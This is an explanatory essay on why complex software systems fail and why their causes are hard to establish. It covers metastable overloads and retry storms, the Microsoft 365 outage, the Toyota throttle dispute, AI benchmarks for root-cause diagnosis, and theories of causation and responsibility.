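An ordinary overload ends when its cause does. A website that slows down because too many people visit at once speeds up again when they leave. The lease system, however, stayed overloaded after the database had recovered. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop, or sustaining effect, keeps it going.

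Bronson and colleagues distinguished three system states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the third state, metastable failure.

Operators run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose, because it is much cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), which extended the framework, gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The requests time out, so no answers arrive to refill the cache, and the overload continues.

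To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 probable cases and added one from Twitter. Retries, in which a program repeats a request that got no answer, sustained more than half of them. Latent defects and engineers' mistakes accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. These figures are rough, since many reports lacked detail and the researchers had to use judgement. Companies also publish reports mainly about serious outages, so the study provides little evidence of how many metastable failures stay small.

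The AWS engineer Brooker (2021) welcomed the first paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Researchers also disagree about the definition. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) treats overload as the usual symptom, and treats the cause as a cycle of components that would each be stabilising on their own. That description fits the AWS outage, because renewing a lease and removing an unresponsive machine both normally keep a system healthy.

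### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second and its clients send 900. A client that gets no answer within a second tries again, up to three times. Then a network fault makes every request time out. Each request now leads to four attempts, so the load rises to 900 × 4 = 3,600 a second.

When the network recovers, the server has a long queue and still receives 3,600 attempts a second. It is working at full capacity, but by the time it reaches an attempt, the client has stopped waiting, so clients keep retrying and the load stays at 3,600. The queue will shrink only if the load falls below 1,000 attempts a second. As long as every request leads to four attempts, demand has to fall below 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 requests a second. Reducing it to 800, which the server would have handled easily before the fault, doesn't help.

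Huang and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold:

C ÷ (w_L × w_C)

C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, w_L is 4 and w_C is 1. At Twitter, capacity fell as well. Longer queues used more memory, so the computers spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory. This slowed their work and made the queues longer still. If overload also halved the example server's capacity, the threshold would drop to 125.

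Between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, the same server with the same demand can be either working or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. How long the trigger lasts also matters, because retries take time to build up. At a demand of 900, the server has room for only 100 extra attempts a second, so it is at risk of getting stuck once retries add 11 per cent to the load. At a demand of 500, retries would have to double the load. If an operator catches the fault before retries reach that level, fixing the fault can still be enough.

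The example assumes that demand stays constant, that every attempt takes the same amount of work, and that only one program retries. In practice, users may give up or reload the page, and large services often pass a request through several programs. If three programs in a row each make up to four attempts, one request can turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the threshold falls below 16 a second.

The most important assumption in this example is that the server spends time on expired attempts, because retries couldn't sustain the failure without that wasted work. If the server could discard expired attempts without spending any time on them and answer only clients that were still waiting, it would complete 1,000 requests a second even under overload. Only 900 new requests would arrive each second, so the overload would soon end by itself.

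### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the day before the ground stop, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes. Many other Microsoft 365 services had problems. The incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows. The defect affected only a configuration used on Exchange Online's network gateways, the servers that connections pass through to reach the service. Three conditions exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no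 disruption without the defect.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes a preliminary report of 15 November that traced the defect to a July update made specifically for the gateways. The update caused lock contention, in which many tasks compete for a lock that lets only one of them use some shared data at a time. Contention gets worse on processors with more cores, which run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

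Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service on the day of the outage. If traffic is spread evenly, each remaining server carries about 16 per cent more than usual (1 ÷ 0.86). The Teams traffic had arrived about 15 hours before the outage, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), so the servers coped with both conditions until the American working day got busy. Then some of them locked up. The system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which is the right response when a few machines fail independently. But these servers had the same defect, and the extra traffic triggered it. Within two hours more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each of those servers would have faced five times its normal share.

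The failure spread across regions despite barriers that should have contained it. Office Watch noted that the preliminary report did not explain why. After the final report, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) listed the failed containment as one of the causes, alongside the defect and the reduced capacity.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. Its usual tools also could not undo the change quickly, because the change was months old. At 7:20 a.m. UTC the next day, engineers began installing an update that restored the earlier code, and they brought the servers back in batches.

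This failure looks at least partly metastable. The servers had still not recovered when the repair began at 2:20 a.m. New York time, long after the North American peak. But the defect was still there, and the working day was starting in Europe. Because the engineers both removed the defect and controlled how the servers came back, we can't tell whether controlling their return would have been enough on its own.

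The two reports give different causes for the missing capacity. The preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated fault the day before, and the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. The cause affects what a company can learn from the outage, because it can reschedule maintenance but not a fault. The final report also corrected the impression that no email had been lost. Some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

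### Countermeasures and what they cost

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the system can handle the rest. Huang and colleagues found it in more than half of their cases. In the retry example, the operator would have to turn away more than 650 of the 900 requests a second until the queue cleared. Engineers who don't understand the feedback loop will also struggle to judge how much to refuse, and if they guess, they may prolong the outage or reboot servers needlessly. At AWS, many requests for new virtual machines still failed after 5:28 a.m. because of limits that engineers had set and did not finish lifting until the afternoon. AWS now plans to improve throttling in one EC2 system so that it admits less work when its queue is long.

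Someone also has to decide which requests take priority. AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, to prioritise requests where a caller was waiting for the answer.

Limiting retries raises the threshold for recovery, as does adding capacity:

| Retries allowed | Capacity (requests per second) | Demand must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 333 |
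| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 900 |

The last row shows how many servers the example would need to be safe at its normal demand if nothing else changed. Three quarters of them would usually be idle.

With fewer retries, more small faults reach the user. If one attempt in a hundred fails at random, cutting the number of retries from three to one raises the failure rate from one request in 100 million to one in 10,000. A retry budget is a compromise that limits retries to a fixed share of all traffic. With a budget of 10 per cent, the load in the example could never exceed 990, just under capacity. But if a local fault made a fifth of requests fail, half of the failed requests would get no second attempt.

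Waiting longer between retries helps during short disturbances because it gives engineers time to act. During long disturbances it only postpones the load, since each request still leads to four attempts. Short timeouts involve a similar trade-off, because they get users past a brief fault quickly but also start the retries sooner. Huang and colleagues mention an AWS outage in June 2014 in which a short timeout helped to start and sustain the overload.

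After the 2025 outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit helps when the checks are wrong, as they were that morning, but it keeps broken servers in use when the checks are right. If 30 of 100 servers have failed and the software can remove only ten, 20 of the remaining 90 can't respond, and roughly two in nine requests will fail at first. Such a limit would probably have done little for Microsoft, whose servers had actually stopped responding.

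AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. That removed the danger, but also the automation that AWS calls crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures.

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread by dividing a service into groups that share as little as possible. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size. If they share traffic and one fails, each remaining group has to take on 11 per cent more, which may overload it. If they are isolated, the other nine are safe, but a tenth of the customers lose service. Isolated groups also need their own spare capacity because they can't use each other's. Office Watch reported that Microsoft said Exchange Online traffic cannot move to a different gateway "for scale reasons", so users had no other way to connect.

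Isolation is also hard to verify, because a forgotten dependency can undo it. During the AWS outage, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every AWS region could not run queries with one kind of login for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up these users through a system in Northern Virginia. AWS described this dependency as a defect.

Companies can also test recovery in advance, and AWS is adding tests of the procedure that restores leases. Such tests carry some risk. The metastable failure at Twitter happened during a test at peak load, and the service recovered only after engineers reduced the load and restarted it.

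Models are a safer way to look for metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies make a retry storm possible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model for the same purpose. But a model covers only the feedback loops that somebody has included, and in 2021 Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. To predict the collapse at AWS, an engineer would first have had to consider what happens when a large part of a region's leases expire in one night.

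## Why the cause is hard to find in software

After an unexpected software failure, investigators know that something went wrong, but the system may not have kept the evidence they need to explain it, or may have kept it where nobody thinks to look.

### Obstacles to diagnosis

An investigator can still examine a cracked axle a week after the failure, but a program's state is a set of values in memory, which later operations overwrite and a restart clears. A value is lost unless someone decided beforehand to record it. Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, which is why its loss has only a probable explanation. Even systems that record a lot of telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that a running system keeps about itself) can miss a fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 542 cases from public collections of failures, most of them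 caused deliberately, and rejected 56 because neither an AI model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry.

Timing faults can disappear when an engineer looks for them. Suppose a program fails only if one task reads a value within a millisecond of another task starting to change it. An engineer adds a line of code that logs each read, which delays the read by two milliseconds. The read now comes after the change is complete, so the program works while the logging is on. Programmers call such a fault a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Rerunning the program doesn't help much if the fault is rare. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, an engineer who thinks they have fixed it needs about 30,000 clean runs to be reasonably sure, because an unfixed program would complete that many without failing about 5 per cent of the time.

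Monitoring software can also miss subtle faults that affect applications, which *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) calls gray failures. For example, test requests sent inside a data centre may all succeed while an overloaded firewall blocks customers outside (The Paper Trail, *Gray Failures*, 2020).

A fault that affects only some requests has a similar effect. Suppose a network card loses one request in a hundred. A monitor sends a test request every ten seconds and raises an alarm after three failures in a row, so that a single lost request doesn't trigger it. Three losses in a row happen about once in a million tests, or once every four months. But a web page that needs 100 requests will load incompletely 63 per cent of the time.

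Huang, Guo and colleagues thought that gray failures cause most major breakdowns in the cloud. Li and Huang (2024) repeated this in *Gray Failure*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure. Both relied on experience and case studies, which are weaker evidence than a count of incidents would be.

Symptoms often appear far from the fault. In one of the cases that Bi and colleagues studied, an online shop's "cart" service checked stock through another service, "inventory". A configuration fault cut inventory off, so every connection to it was refused. Cart's error rate rose from about 2 per cent to 33 per cent, and customers saw errors on the shop's front page. Inventory no longer received requests, so it reported no errors. An engineer looking for the service with the most errors would have picked cart. Engineers can also mistake the type of problem. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers at first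 took an internal fault for an attack.

Different owners often hold different parts of the telemetry. The dispute between the FAA and L3Harris over the ground stop logs is an extreme example. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident response, says that one difficulty engineers face is diagnostic information scattered across support systems. The problem is worse when the fault lies between two systems. According to *Lecture 5 Failures*, university slides that summarise a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues, such failures typically happen because two connected services interpret something differently. Each owner can then inspect its own system and correctly report that it works as designed.

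### What incident reports reveal

Public records don't reliably show how often engineers find the cause of an outage. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine cloud services that publish incident reports. They dropped three services because most of those services' reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs, and they dropped AWS because it had published only 17 reports. Many reports from the remaining five contained little more than a statement that the problem was over. When a report gives no cause, outsiders can't tell whether engineers never found it or the company chose not to publish it.

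Published diagnosis times are also hard to generalise from. AWS needed 50 minutes to identify the DNS fault in October 2025, but it publishes too few reports to show what is typical. Service can also return before anyone knows the cause, as it did after the ground stop, and the failure may then happen again. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) looked at a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that incidents with the same or similar causes often recurred within a short time, partly because the first response had not resolved the cause.

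The share of incidents caused by interactions is also uncertain, because a report that names one faulty component may leave out others that were just as necessary for the failure. The count of metastable failures at AWS doesn't establish that share, since they are only one type of interaction failure.

### Toyota and unintended acceleration

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer used that reading to control the motor that opened the throttle. Some drivers reported that their cars accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled cars because floor mats could trap the pedal and because some pedals stuck, but many people suspected the electronics. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates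 car safety in the United States, asked NASA to investigate.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry. The engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools, took apart parts from complainants' cars, and exposed six of these cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. The interference sometimes slowed or stalled the engine but never made a car accelerate. They also reviewed complaints to NHTSA from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Complaints did not jump when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they increased with publicity.

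NASA could think of two ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without recording a fault code. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal. In one complainant's car, the engineers found a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal, that had caused the first of these faults, but they found no sign in warranty data that such faults were common. The other possibility was that the main processor's software could malfunction in a way that the second processor, which monitored it, didn't detect. The engineers found no path in the code that would lead to this.

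NASA concluded that the electronics probably did not cause the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, he said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." NHTSA thought that in most cases drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake, and data recorders in cars it inspected in 2010 supported this.

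In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a September 2007 crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Yoshida (2013) reported in *Toyota Case* that, of several hundred such cases, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on embedded systems, the computers built into machines. One of them, Michael Barr, had spent about 18 months with a team studying Toyota's code in a secure room.

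Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe 24 tasks that were all supposed to keep running on the main processor. The operating system used one bit of memory per task to mark it as active. If an error changed that bit, the task stopped. One task, which Barr called Task X, calculated the throttle position from the pedal and contained the main processor's fail-safes, and most fault codes depended on it. If Task X stopped, the throttle would stay at its last setting, and the fail-safes that should have responded would stop too. The watchdog, a timer that resets a computer when its software stops checking in, could not detect the failure of most individual tasks.

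Barr also said NASA had worked with wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but it could not. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 per cent of its stack, but Barr calculated 94 per cent. The stack holds temporary data and can overwrite other memory if it overflows. Although NASA reported unrestricted access to the source code, Barr said NASA never received the monitoring chip's code. Toyota did not have a copy either, because a supplier had written it.

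In one test, engineers stopped Task X while a Camry was accelerating back to a cruise control speed of 68 miles per hour. The car went past 90, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds. Barr concluded that the Bookout crash had more likely than not happened because Task X stopped. Another expert, Philip Koopman, cited 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle had been open while the driver braked, according to his slides (2014). The jury found against Toyota, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

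The software engineer David Cummings reviewed the trial material for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) and found the theory unconvincing. He argued that nearly all software has bugs, and that finding some does not show they caused a particular crash. Carmakers have hired his company since the review, but readers can check his main objection against Barr's own slides. It concerns the Brake Echo Check, a fail-safe on the monitoring chip. If Task X is dead and the driver presses or releases the brake, the chip detects that the main processor has not registered the change. It returns the throttle to idle within about a fifth of a second, and later stalls the engine.

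| Driver's foot when Task X dies | Throttle | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Stuck open | Pressing the brake cuts the power |
| On the brake | Already at idle | The brakes work normally |
| On neither pedal | Already at idle | Pressing the brake cuts the power |
| On both pedals | Stuck open | The power stays on until the driver releases the brake |

The last row describes a real danger, which Barr's side demonstrated in a test. But that scenario did not fit Barr's account of the crash, which assumed that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal. The cruise control test did not fit either, because cruise control was off. His theory therefore required another fault, such as a failure of the Brake Echo Check or a second memory error that opened the throttle. Barr said that memory errors can spread "like ricocheting bullets", but as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine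 objected, he had no evidence that either error had occurred and no specific bug that would cause them.

NHTSA made similar criticisms in 2015 when it rejected a petition about Corollas. Barr had not identified a specific defect or reproduced the failure in real driving, and he had argued that nobody could test for it exhaustively. With 24 tasks there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations of stopped and running tasks, and each task can stop in thousands of different states.

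NHTSA tested part of the theory by checking complaints and warranty data for signs that Task X had stopped running in ordinary cars. If it had, some drivers would have reported an accelerator that no longer responded in either direction, or a sudden loss of power when they braked, and mechanics would have found the fault code of the Brake Echo Check. NHTSA saw no sign of this. This is good evidence that Task X stopping on its own was not a common problem, but weaker evidence against a rare combination of errors, which might produce other symptoms.

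NASA and the jury were also answering different questions. NASA looked for a demonstrable malfunction that might explain many complaints. The jury had to decide whether the software had more likely than not caused one crash. If 99 per cent of the 3,054 Toyota complaints had causes other than faulty electronics, about 30 drivers would still have been right to blame the car, but their cases would be far too few to stand out in the statistics.

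To find the cause in any one case, investigators needed a record of what the software had been doing. NASA noted that there was no way to capture the software's state before an event, and the 2005 Camry's data recorder stored nothing from before a crash. After a restart, the engine would run normally again. Barr admitted that he therefore could not be certain which defect was responsible.

Better recorders narrow the dispute but do not always end it. Corollas from 2009 onwards keep about five seconds of data on speed, braking and the accelerator signal, and NHTSA used these data to attribute some crashes to pedal errors. In Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, a critic objected that the recorded engine speed was too low for a driver who had floored the accelerator. The recorder also stores the voltage from the pedal sensor, not the position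 of the driver's foot, so the double sensor fault that NASA described would look much like a pressed pedal in the data.

### Tools that recover an explanation

Distributed tracing helps when symptoms appear far from the fault. It gives each incoming request an identifier and passes it along with every call the request causes. Each service records the calls it receives, including where each call came from, how long it took and whether it succeeded. Software assembles these records into a tree so an engineer can see where an error or delay began.

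But a service can't record a call that never reaches it. In the shop example, the inventory service's records stopped. Tracing also misses connections that are not calls, such as two services that slow each other down by using the same disk. To save money, companies often keep only a sample of traces. If a company keeps one request in 1,000 and a fault affects five, the chance that it kept any of those five is about half a per cent. Traces also usually stop when a request passes into another company's system.

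Record and replay is designed for faults that disappear when the program is run again. A program behaves the same way each time if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. The recorder therefore saves everything that could differ, such as incoming messages, clock readings and the order in which tasks ran. Engineers can then repeat the failure as often as they need and examine it without changing it.

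The recorder has to be on before the failure, and it slows the program down. Recording the order in which several processor cores use the same memory slows it down especially. The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, avoids this by running all of a program's threads on a single core, but this makes some programs much slower and can hide faults that occur only when two cores work at once. For a failure like the Amazon outage, engineers would need matching recordings from a great many machines. A replay also only repeats what happened. To find out whether a different design would have prevented the failure, an engineer has to change something, and the recorded inputs may then no longer match the changed program.

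With fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a suspected fault and observe what follows. Unlike the other two tools, this can directly show that a fault is able to produce a certain outcome, but it can't establish that the fault occurred in a particular case. Barr's tests showed how a Camry behaves when Task X stops running, but they didn't show whether this happened in 2007. Investigators can still use such results to decide what to look for in old records, as NHTSA's search for symptoms shows.

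### How well AI diagnoses incidents

AI systems have quickly become much better at finding the causes of software failures. OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 335 failures with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. In its first results, the best model solved about 11 per cent of them, even with a specialised agent, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In October 2026, Bi and colleagues reported up to 88.9 per cent accuracy on 90 cases drawn from eight collections, including OpenRCA, with GPT-6.1 Sol working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each case took under five minutes and cost about 26 cents. The best method without a language model got 38.9 per cent right, and random guessing would get 5.5 per cent.

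The two scores measure slightly different things. An OpenRCA task can require the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began to within a minute, and an answer counts only if everything requested is correct. Bi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the first component it named was the right one. They had also removed cases without visible evidence. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites earlier results on OpenRCA's own scoring, the best of which are between 34 and 47 per cent, depending on the system tested. But those came from DeepSeek-V3, a much older model, so they probably understate what current models can do. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest models of 2026 either.

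Both studies suggest that engineers should let the model decide how to investigate. Bi and colleagues compared simple set-ups, which give the model data and tools, with five published agents that prescribe parts of the investigation. On three mid-range models, the simple set-ups averaged 65 to 77 per cent, compared with 16 to 53 per cent for the published agents.

The shop case shows how a fixed procedure can fail. One published agent's procedure did not include reading logs, and the agent wrongly identified cart as the cause. Another followed the chain of calls as far as cart and gave the same answer. Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen, so they missed the collapse in requests to inventory. A model that could write its own database queries found cart's failed connections in the logs, checked how many requests inventory was receiving, and identified inventory as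 the cause.

When Gopal and Krishnan removed a five-step procedure from their own system, the number of cases it solved rose from 11 to 22 of 78, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They saw a larger effect when they kept the procedure and gave the model rules about what particular faults look like, which a separate agent had extracted from failures in a sister deployment. The system then solved 28 cases. Knowledge of the particular system still matters, and a company can supply that knowledge only if it has kept good records of earlier failures.

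Reliability depends on the model. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, three identical runs of Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent. With Sol, the scores varied by about one percentage point. Roughly one in eight of Sol's first answers was still wrong, and engineers who follow a wrong answer during an outage lose time. They can reduce this risk by checking the evidence cited in the answer, which in the shop case was a single line in the logs.

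These benchmark results don't show how much faster companies recover from real outages. They also provide little evidence about interaction failures, because Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, and nearly all their answer keys list a single component. A model would probably have passed such a test on the Amazon outage by identifying the DNS records, though most of the disruption came after AWS had repaired them.

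## What counts as the cause, and who answers for it

Even with a complete record of events, investigators of an interaction failure can still disagree about which of several conditions was the cause.

### An outage that needed four conditions

Lawyers and engineers often use the but-for test, which counts a condition as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose an online service fails only when four conditions hold at once, much as in the Microsoft 365 outage described earlier: a latent defect, reduced capacity, extra traffic from another service, and the busiest hour of the day. All four pass the test, so investigators cannot use it to single one out.

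They could instead divide the outage among the conditions. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort, now called the Shapley value. To apply it here, they would consider every order in which the conditions could arrive one at a time, and for each order assign the outage to the condition whose arrival sets it off. Four conditions can arrive in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The outage always starts when the last condition arrives, and each condition is last in six orders, so each gets a quarter of the outage.

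The company can't decide what to fix from equal shares alone. It can't prevent the busiest hour, removing the defect might take an engineer a day, and spare capacity costs money every month. The conditions may also differ in how much other trouble they cause. If five of the company's last 12 outages wouldn't have happened without the capacity shortage, and only one wouldn't have happened without the defect, extra capacity could be the better investment, even though both have the same share in this outage.

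The shares also depend on how investigators count the conditions. If they split "reduced capacity" into planned maintenance and a lack of spare servers, there are five conditions, and the defect's share drops to a fifth even though the outage is the same.

People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause, a habit H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When a building burns down, people don't call oxygen the cause, although the fire needed it. Microsoft reasoned the same way when it called the other conditions normal and blamed the defect. This is often sensible, but the company that runs a system usually has the most say in what counts as normal, and its customers may disagree.

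### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test gives a wrong answer when either of two conditions would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a shop's website needs both its database and its login service, and both fail at nine o'clock. The site would still have gone down if only one of them had failed, so by the but-for test neither failure caused the outage.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related pattern, preemption, one cause acts first and keeps the other from having any effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

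Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, have worked on a definition that handles such cases since 2001. It describes a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. In Halpern's 2015 version, a variable's having a certain value is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The variable had that value, and the outcome happened.
2. One can choose some of the other variables, hold them at the values they actually had, and then avoid the outcome by changing the suspected cause.
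3. If the suspected cause combines several variables, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test if no other variables are chosen. Every but-for cause therefore also passes the new test, including all four conditions in the earlier example.

Preemption shows what the second condition adds. Suppose two faulty clean-up programs are set to delete the same customer file. Program A deletes it at 2:00, and Program B runs at 2:05 and finds nothing to delete. Holding fixed the fact that B deleted nothing, we can see that the file would have survived if A had not run, so A is a cause. If B had not run, A would still have deleted the file, whatever else we hold fixed, so B is not a cause.

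The website case is harder. Removing only one of the two failures would not keep the site up, whichever facts about that morning are held fixed. Removing both would, so the 2015 definition treats the two failures together as the cause and each as part of it. The earlier versions of the definition called each failure a cause because they let the investigator imagine that the other component had worked.

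| Situation | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions needed | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Either enough, both act | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | Both together are the cause |
| Either enough, one acts first | Neither is a cause | The first is a cause | The first is a cause |

What counts as the cause depends on which variables the investigator includes. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to burn down a forest. If the investigator adds a variable for whether the match started the fire without lightning, the lightning becomes a cause and the match is no longer even part of one. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the choice of variables shows what the investigator cares about. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) likewise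 accepts that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another. But in a dispute like the one between the FAA and L3Harris, each side could present a model that suits it.

Halpern also restricts the definition to models without feedback. Retries that keep an overload going create feedback, so an investigator would need a separate variable for the load at each moment, and the model would soon become very large. Researchers are still extending the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites work from 2025 that adapts this line of research to systems whose behaviour is partly random. Halpern knew of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and thought the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

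### The dispute over root causes

Many companies write a "root cause analysis" after an outage. The best-known criticism of the idea of a root cause is in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short 1998 treatise by Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals and later in software.

Cook argued that hazardous systems have many layers of defence, which stop most small failures, so a catastrophe requires several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Such systems always contain flaws, which people regard as minor because no single one does any harm. He thought that calling one of them the root cause afterwards reflects a need to blame something rather than a technical understanding of the accident. Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know the outcome think the operators should have seen it coming.

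Cook also thought that the usual remedies do little good. The mix of flaws keeps changing, so the same accident is already very unlikely to happen again, and measures to prevent it add complexity and new ways to fail.

Software engineers took up these ideas. A blog post about web operations, *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), attributes the search for single causes to the reductionism of modern science. *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) recommends that investigators study interactions instead of causes.

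Cook's first argument applies to an accident like the four-condition outage, but it shows that there were several causes, not that looking for causes is a mistake. His claim about repetition is weaker for software, because every copy of a program has the same defect until somebody removes it. The second 737 MAX crash happened in much the same way as the first. The study of Microsoft's email service described earlier found that similar incidents often recurred within a short time. In cases like these, fixing one known cause can prevent a lot of harm.

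Defenders of root causes reply that an organisation needs to choose where to act. Engineers can't change everything, and "root cause" can simply mean the place chosen for them to work on next. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that investigators trace events backwards until they reach a familiar cause they know how to fix.

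Identifying a cause by where one could intervene is practical, but the answer then depends on who is looking. After the same outage, a programmer may stop at the defect, a manager at the testing procedure and a regulator at the contract. Each may have found a good place to intervene, but it is a mistake to treat that choice as a finding about blame. A report can avoid this by listing every condition known to have been necessary for the outage and explaining separately why the company will change some of them and not others.

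### Many hands

Even when everyone agrees on the causes, it can be unclear who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson held individuals responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do, and if they did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He also did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. On this view, responsibility, unlike a Shapley share, does not shrink as more people are involved, so four people can each be fully responsible for one outcome.

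The condition about ignorance causes the most difficulty in large technical projects. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. Whether that excuses him depends on whether he should have known. But a company can divide work so finely that nobody clearly has a duty to know.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Moss and colleagues including Nissenbaum, argues that machine learning strengthens all four barriers. More people are involved, because one group may collect the data, another train a general model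 and a third adapt it. Developers who expect a model to be wrong in a certain percentage of cases can also treat any particular mistake as part of that percentage rather than as somebody's fault.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, but here the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

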